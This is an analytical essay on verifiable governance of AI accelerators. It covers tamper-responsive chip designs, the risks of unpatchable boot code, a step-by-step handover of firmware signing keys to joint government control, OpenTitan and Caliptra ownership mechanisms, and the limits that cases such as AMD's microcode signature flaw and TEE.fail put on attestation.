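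Designers can also separate dangerous functions from the updatable parts inside the chip's enclosure. If someone tampers with a flexHEG device, it erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism entirely separate from the updatable processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

### The cost of unpatchable code

The main objection to permanent limits is that their code may contain a flaw. The Tegra X1, an NVIDIA chip used in the Nintendo Switch games console, had a flaw in its read-only start-up code. MITRE's *TID-220* describes how an error in the recovery mode let attackers bypass the signature check and run their own firmware. The flaw could be fixed only in newly made consoles. In June 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in the start-up code of Apple's A12 and A13 chips that no software update can fix, according to MacRumors'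 *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026).

The consequences depend on who benefits from the flaw. If the flaw lets hackers steal the owner's data, the owner will want a repair and may accept a workaround in other firmware or replace the chip. If it lets the owner escape a limit, the owner has no reason to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie note that the same problem affects a ratchet based on voluntary updates, because nobody can force owners to install a repair.

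One reply is that every chip with secure boot already has this problem. MITRE's *CWE-1310* explains that some of the code that checks patches can never be patched itself. What matters in practice is how much more permanent code a design adds, since a small amount is easier to examine or prove correct. Petrie's licence circuits are small, but thousands of identical ones would share any design error. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some with different cryptography. This reply is convincing for a licence check or a location circuit, but much weaker for a baseline that has to run useful workloads.

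Another reply is to allow small patches to the permanent code. MITRE suggests storing them in fuses, which limits their size and number. But the patching mechanism can have flaws too. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security in small Arm processors, describes an NXP chip with a controller for patching its read-only code. Attackers without special privileges could use the controller to gain more control over the chip, and its firmware had a separate flaw that let them run their own code. Whoever can sign the patches might also be able to remove the limit.

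A flaw also matters less to a treaty on training once the affected chips are too old to be useful for leading AI work, though they may still run important services.

### A location-only chip and a later compute limit

Suppose a US company sells a chip in January 2027 with location verification as its only governance function, and in January 2030 the major states agree to cap training runs at 10^26 operations. New demands on chips are plausible even without a treaty. Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America.

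If the chip accepts any signed update, the maker can add a licence check or a rough cap on computing, provided the silicon has the necessary counters and protected memory. Owners could still decline to install the update.

The effect of **a rule about future rules** depends on the wording chosen in 2027. A rule that no update may stop or slow the chip would reassure buyers but prevent an enforced cap. A rule that no update may restrict runs below 10^25 operations would allow a cap, but the states couldn't lower it to 10^24 if better algorithms later made runs of that size dangerous.

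**With a baseline ruleset**, the cap could apply to large runs while clusters of up to 128 chips kept working. The hardware would have to verify cluster size, which a location-only chip probably can't do. A simpler baseline could guarantee every workload a tenth of the chip's normal speed, but 100,000 H100s at that speed could still reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days.

**With a ratchet**, the chip would refuse the cap because its original rules allow training runs of any size. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could make binding commitments that lock their chips into a set of rules for a fixed time. A ratchet could make an exception for restrictions the owner requests. This would help states that want to prove they are complying, but it would not bind an owner who refused.

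If the chip's functions were fixed, nobody could add the cap, but the location check would still help inspectors. At the rate used earlier, a site needs about 7,900 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in a year. Inspectors could therefore focus on sites at least that large, as long as they also checked for smaller sites working together and runs lasting more than a year. They would need another way to count chips in the United States, because Huizenga's proposed version of the Chip Security Act does not apply there.

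An enforced cap would need new or retrofitted hardware. By January 2030, chips sold three years earlier might be close to the end of their use in leading AI work, but those sold in 2029 would not. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if makers waited until then to start redesigning their chips, chips without the cap would remain relevant until at least late 2033.

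## Could chips sold under one state's key come under joint control that a rival would trust?

If governments agree on joint control of AI chips, many of the chips will already be in data centres and will accept updates signed by their maker alone. To change this, the maker would have to sign an update that ends its power to act alone. Rival states would also want proof that the maker had kept no other means of access, and providing that proof may be harder than handing over control.

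### The handover, step by step

Suppose that in 2027 a US company sells a chip that accepts any firmware the company has signed. In 2030 five governments, including the United States and China, agree to control updates under a 4-of-5 rule. The chips are running release 5. If the hardware allows it, the handover could go as follows.

1. Each government creates a private key and gives the others the matching public key in person, so that nobody can substitute a different one.
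2. The maker writes release 6, which contains the five public keys, the threshold of four and code that counts signatures. Inspectors from all five governments build it from the source code and check the hash.
3. At least four governments sign release 6. The maker also signs it with the old update key, because chips running release 5 check only that signature.
4. Owners install release 6. Each chip stores the new list of approvers next to the old key and restarts.
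5. The chip checks release 6 against the new list. If the release starts correctly, the chip disables the old key and raises its minimum version from 5 to 6.
6. The chip signs an attestation report with the hashes of its firmware and approver list, its minimum version and its debugging status. An international body compares the report with its register of chips.

The chip keeps the old key until release 6 has started, because a single wrong digit in the new list could otherwise leave the chip with no usable key. It also raises the minimum version, because the maker alone controls release 5 and anyone who reinstalled that release would undo the handover.

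The international body could also test a sample of chips. The chips should reject a harmless release 7 that only the maker has signed, and accept one that four governments have signed without the maker. These tests would catch an accidental error, but not a hidden function that gives the maker control only when the chip receives a secret code.

A new approver list also doesn't remove functions already on the chip. Until step 5, the maker controls the firmware of every processor, and a dormant shut-off in any of them would remain after the handover. The governments would need to inspect and sign all of the chip's firmware, not just the part that counts signatures.

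### What could undo it

The most serious obstacle is a maker's public key in read-only memory. If the start-up code checks the first replaceable file against that key, the maker can always sign a new first file that skips the governments' check. A promise to destroy the private key would not help much, because nobody can prove that no copy exists. Revoking the key could be worse, because a chip with secure boot checks signatures every time it starts. If it rejected its only key, its own firmware would no longer run.

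A spare copy of the firmware can also bring back the old rules. Many chips keep one in case the main copy is damaged. OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, tries a second slot if the signature check on the first one fails, according to its *Secure Boot* document. If the spare copy on a governed chip were still release 5, someone could restore the maker's control by damaging release 6, unless the minimum version applied to both slots.

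Makers also keep keys for debugging and repairs. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, a valid signature can put a finished chip into a debug mode with up to eight levels of access. When someone unlocks debugging, Caliptra erases its secrets and records the debug state in its attestation certificates. A maker that kept a debug key could therefore take a chip out of joint control, but could no longer pass it off as a normal one. OpenTitan chips in the state meant for returned units accept test and development keys that they would reject in normal use.

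Some chips may never install release 6. If the register lists 100,000 chips and 95,000 attest to the new approver list, the other 5,000 may be broken, hidden or still under the maker's sole control. At the rate used earlier, 5,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about 58 days. Licences or firmware lifetimes would eventually stop these chips, but only if they were in place before the handover.

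Foreign owners would have a good reason to install release 6 if it only ended the maker's sole control, but less reason if it also brought a new limit on training. The issuing state could also block the handover by ordering the maker not to sign. A buyer who wants joint control as protection in a crisis would need to complete the handover beforehand.

### OpenTitan's replaceable owner

OpenTitan has a detailed design for transferring control of a chip. It distinguishes the "Silicon Creator", which puts the first keys into the chip, from the "Silicon Owner", which signs most of the later firmware. The Silicon Owner is whoever holds the signing keys, which doesn't have to be the company that bought the chip.

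OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes a process much like the handover above. The current owner erases its secrets and signs a command that unlocks the chip. Either the current owner or the Silicon Creator then signs the new owner's public keys, and the chip writes them into the unused slot of its two key slots. The chip disables the old keys only after the new owner's code has started successfully. From then on, its attestation certificates carry the new owner's identity.

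In a newer draft of the protocol, the current owner can name the next owner when unlocking the chip, so nobody else can claim it in transit. OpenTitan also suggests keeping the owner's most important key offline and requiring several people to approve its use. Five governments could therefore act as a single owner by using a threshold signature. The chip would not count their separate approvals, so it could not show which governments had signed.

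For a rival state, the main weakness is that the Silicon Creator stays the same even when the chip changes owners. The Creator signs the start-up code that checks the owner's firmware and carries out ownership transfers, so it could sign a new version that ignores the owner's keys. OpenTitan considers this arrangement a benefit because a new owner has to trust only the Creator and not any previous owner. That is reasonable for a company buying used equipment, but a Chinese buyer of a US chip would worry most about the Creator.

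The Creator can also restrict its signature on this stage to particular devices by including their identifiers in the data it signs. Engineers can use this to keep experimental code off other chips, but the same format already allows targeted updates.

OpenTitan has four slots for each of two types of Creator key, and each slot can be blank, in use or revoked. If someone steals a key, the slots protect only chips made after the theft becomes known. Spare slots help with a handover only if they can be filled safely on chips already sold.

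A manufacturer can also turn off ownership transfer. One OpenTitan option gives the chip a fixed owner for life, and the newer draft lets an owner choose a mode in which the unlocking key cannot change the owner. Both options help prevent someone from stealing control of the chip, but a mandate meant to allow a later handover would have to forbid fixed ownership and restrict use of the other mode.

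### Caliptra's owner fuses

Caliptra makes a partial handover possible on chips already in use. According to CHIPS Alliance, the manufacturer burns the hash of the vendor's public keys into fuses at the factory, but someone can burn in the owner's hash later. The owner's hash can cover several keys. A maker could leave the owner's fuses blank in 2027, and the five governments could burn in the hash of their joint key in 2030.

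This would create the 2-of-2 rule described earlier, in which each side has a veto. The rule would protect against surveillance and a hidden shut-off in new Caliptra firmware, but not against being cut off from updates, because the issuing state could order the maker not to sign.

CHIPS Alliance lets each chip's designer decide who may burn fuses in the field. That decision is critical because whoever burned the owner's hash first could lock out everyone else. Burning a fuse is also permanent, so the governments could not simply burn a new hash if they later changed the list.

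Hillier and Zhang, in a specification written at NVIDIA for the Open Compute Project, propose a method that doesn't burn the owner's key into fuses. The owner has one key for signing firmware and another for authorising changes of ownership. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes how Caliptra can do this. The chip keeps both public keys in a record in ordinary memory and protects the record with a keyed checksum:

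*K* = KDF(*S*, *n*)

tag = HMAC(*K*, record)

Here *S* is a secret unique to the chip, *n* is the number of burned fuses, KDF is a function that derives a key, and HMAC is the checksum. Locking in an owner burns one fuse, and releasing the owner burns another. The first owner's record is valid when *n* is 1. After a release and a second lock, *n* is 3, so even a saved copy of the first record fails the check. Each handover uses two fuses, while burning a new hash would take 384 bits.

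The specification also includes a vendor override, which removes a locked owner when a chip comes back for repair. CHIPS Alliance calls the vendor's key for this the "highest privilege key in the system". The override is useful if an owner loses a key, but a vendor under government orders could also use it to remove the governments' joint key. Hillier and Zhang suggest that vendors could let owners disable the override but don't require this, so a mandate for joint control would have to require it.

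Hillier and Zhang also want a change of ownership to reset the chip's minimum firmware version to the vendor's baseline. This lets a new owner set its own policy, but the chip could then accept releases that the approvers had retired, provided the new owner signed them. Under a mandate, it would be safer to keep the higher minimum.

### Choices to make at the factory

Firmware updates cannot add a key slot or rewrite read-only code, so a government that might want joint control in 2030 has to require the necessary parts in the chips it buys or exports in 2027.

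| Requirement at manufacture | Reason | Design to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Spare key slots for the first replaceable stage | Approvers can add their keys before the chip disables the maker's | A maker's key that nobody can replace |
| A replaceable list of approvers and threshold | The rule can change from one signature to four of five | A fixed owner |
| One minimum version for all start-up paths | No path can run the release that obeys the maker alone | A reset at each change of ownership |
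| Debug and repair keys that approvers can revoke | The maker cannot bypass the new list | A compulsory vendor override |
| Attestation of keys, versions and debug state | Outsiders can confirm the handover | A report that gives only a firmware hash |
| A way to renew the chip's identity | Outsiders do not depend on a secret the maker may have copied | An identity based only on factory secrets |

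Caliptra already does much of what the attestation row requires. Its certificates include a combined hash of the vendor's and owner's keys, the debug state and the fuse that turns off anti-rollback protection.

The last row covers the risk that an attestation report doesn't come from the chip in question. CHIPS Alliance warns that someone in the supply chain could copy a chip's secret before delivery and later impersonate the chip. A dishonest maker could do the same, using the copied secret to report the new approver list while the real chip still obeyed the old key.

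Caliptra lets the owner burn fresh random data into the chip after delivery. The chip combines this data with its factory secret to create a new identity, which someone who copied only the factory secret cannot reproduce. The chip has only two slots for such data, and both may already be full when it is sold second-hand. For a later handover, one slot would need to be kept free, and inspectors would need to watch the process to know which physical chip received the new identity.

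### Checking the silicon

Attestation also assumes that the hardware works as its designers say. Petrie and Aarne's design goals for flexHEG include allowing third parties to verify this and rule out backdoors for secret surveillance or control.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security processors would satisfy rival states. Companies usually design them to resist less determined attackers, rush them to market and sell them to buyers who can't judge their security. The processors' security functions may also be too closely tied to proprietary parts of the chip for other makers to copy. Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra are easier to examine. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body could start with an imperfect standard based on existing technology and replace it later.

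In October 2023, outside experts at NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra. They set out to check, among other things, whether the chip could silently omit firmware hashes from its records and how well it resisted faults an attacker deliberately causes. A rival government could repeat such a review with its own experts. If firmware is closed, even a large distributor may not know what it contains. Red Hat says in *CVE-2024-56161* that it has "very limited to no visibility" into the binary files that hardware vendors supply for its Linux customers.

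Reviewing a chip's design doesn't show that the factory made that design. To check this, inspectors could remove a chip's layers one by one, photograph the circuits and compare them with the published layout. In 2023, researchers in Germany used this approach to find 37 of 40 small changes that colleagues had made to four chip layouts. Those chips had features labelled 28 to 90 nanometres, far larger than those on a modern accelerator. Inspection also destroys the chip. It is therefore more practical for a small security processor made with older technology than for an H100.

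Since inspectors can't destroy every chip, they would have to take random samples. If 1 per cent of a large fleet had altered processors, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300). If only 10 chips in 100,000 were altered, inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 to have the same chance of finding one.

Sampling is therefore better at catching an owner who evades a training limit than a state that spies on a particular customer. Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking rules on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips, but a few might be enough to leak a company's secrets. If a maker put a hidden circuit in every chip, inspectors could find it by examining any one chip closely enough.

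Inspectors would also have to make sure nobody changed the other chips afterwards. Aarne and Petrie propose oversight of production and a registry of factories, relevant chips and data centres. They also expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations, as they do with nuclear weapons technology.

Ansari argues that the right standard is evidence of tampering, as in International Atomic Energy Agency checks, rather than unbreakable hardware. This makes sense for a training limit, since a state that expects to be caught may decide not to cheat. It is less reassuring for a shut-off, because the buyer might discover the tampering only after the chips had stopped.

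### Two processors from rival blocs

If two blocs can't agree on a trusted processor, Aarne and Petrie suggest using one from each. Both would follow the same specification, and all data would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock down. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor, and countries outside both blocs would only have to trust the two blocs not to collude.

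Each processor would separately count the approvers' signatures on an update. If one had a hidden function that accepted the maker's signature alone, the other would still reject the update. The design could also block the leak described earlier, in which firmware hides data in the random part of a signature. But two uncompromised processors that each generated their own random number would produce different signatures, so they would need a signature method with no random part or a random number that both helped to generate.

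Aarne and Petrie illustrate the cost of using two processors with a hypothetical increase in overhead from 5 to 10 per cent, or from $1,500 to $3,000 on a $30,000 accelerator. In their technical report, they guess that developers might tolerate extra costs of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulation and 20 per cent with high-level support. By that guess, two processors would be too expensive for an ordinary domestic rule but affordable for a treaty that governments strongly wanted.

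The larger problem is that either bloc could use a lockdown to disable the chip. It could build its processor to give a wrong answer on a chosen date, and the mismatch would stop the chip. Duplication protects against secret permissions and leaks, but it raises the number of parties that can shut the chip down from one to two. Falling back to a baseline ruleset after a mismatch would reduce the damage, but a bloc could then force its rival's chips down to the baseline. An accidental bug in either processor would have the same effect.

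The two processors and the part that compares their outputs also need protection from tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one secure enclosure inside another, with each bloc building one. They consider physical protection a good candidate for a new joint design because it is harder for experts to prove that an enclosure is secure than to check code and circuit logic after the fact.

A cheaper arrangement would have each bloc build the protection for the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for the enclosure. Bloc A would build bloc B's enclosure and would want it to be hard to break open, and B could stop A from exploiting a hidden weakness by keeping A's staff away from the chips. Aarne and Petrie reject the arrangement for the processor that enforces the rules, because A could use a hidden flaw in it to restrict B's chips. Keeping A's staff away might not prevent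 this, because licences and updates have to reach the processor from outside.

Neither arrangement makes the accelerator itself trustworthy. If a US company designed the accelerator, two independent processors could monitor its inputs and outputs but could not stop a circuit inside it from shutting it down after a certain number of hours.

### When update checks fail

All of these plans depend on the chip checking signatures correctly. In 2025 AMD disclosed that many of its processors failed to do this for microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. The processors should accept only microcode that AMD has signed, but an attacker with administrator rights could load other code. According to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025), Google reported the flaw, which came from a weakness in the method for verifying signatures.

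Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* lists the affected designs as Zen 1 to Zen 5, which cover AMD's main processors since 2017. AMD rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10 and warned that an attacker could read or alter a customer's work inside a protected virtual machine. The complete fix was an update to the server's start-up software (BIOS), which equipment makers had to pass on to their customers. A separate firmware update supported attestation on repaired systems.

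The flaw was in processors that run ordinary software, not in AI accelerators, but joint control would need checks much like the one that failed. More approvers would not have helped, because the attacker didn't need anyone's private key. The attack required administrator rights, which the owner of a data centre has. Approvers would therefore need attestation or expiring licences to find or stop chips whose owners chose not to install the repair.

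Attestation can fail as well. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server intercepts the traffic between its main processor and memory. They recovered the keys that such processors use to sign attestation reports, so a valid report no longer guaranteed that it came from a properly protected machine.

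SecurityWeek reports that the attack worked on the newest protections from Intel and AMD and also broke GPU attestation. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, so a customer could receive a valid report about GPU work that ran without that protection. The stolen keys came from main processors, so the attack is weaker evidence about the security of reports signed with a GPU's own key.

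Neither Intel nor AMD treated the attack as a defect to repair. Intel (2025) named several generations of its Xeon server processors and repeated that its products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position. Caliptra's specification likewise excludes attacks that open the chip's package. These limits may be reasonable if the server's owner is honest and the attacker is far away. Under a treaty, the suspected cheater may be a government that owns the building, the servers and a well-equipped laboratory. Resisting such an owner would require tamper protection and inspections as well as better signature checks.

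### Would a rival accept the chips?

Chinese official statements show distrust of US control over chips, but they do not show what China would think of joint control. The internet regulator's 2025 accusation against the H20 was about backdoors. In July 2026 China's embassy in Washington objected to plans to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the US defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The spokesperson, Liu Chang, called on the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" and to respect free trade rules, but the quoted statement does not mention firmware or update keys. US-China talks on AI in 2026 are not publicly known to have produced any agreement on joint control.

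Whether a rival would trust joint control probably depends on the chips' use and the alternative. For chips it already owns, the alternative is leaving the maker in sole control, so even a handover like Caliptra's, with a veto for each side, would be an improvement. A Chinese cloud company might accept that arrangement for commercial work. For military systems or power grids, a remaining risk of shut-off would be a strong reason to use Chinese chips, even if they were slower.

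However, Chinese chips would not solve the problem for a treaty, because the United States would have the same doubts about firmware signed by a Chinese maker and would want the same access to designs, samples and update keys. Each state may prefer to build its own chips, but it would still have to let its rival check them.

As a compromise, each side could keep its own accelerators and add a jointly designed processor and enclosure to them. Petrie and Aarne note that retrofitting could be especially important for countries that aren't allowed to buy the newest NVIDIA chips. The added parts would be easier to detach than circuits inside the accelerator, so the enclosure would have to reveal or prevent their removal.

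Waiting could also make a handover less useful. Ansari argues that hardware controls are practical partly because few companies can make advanced chips, and warns that this concentration is declining. If China replaces imported accelerators with its own, a handover by US makers will cover a shrinking share of the computing power that a treaty would need to govern.
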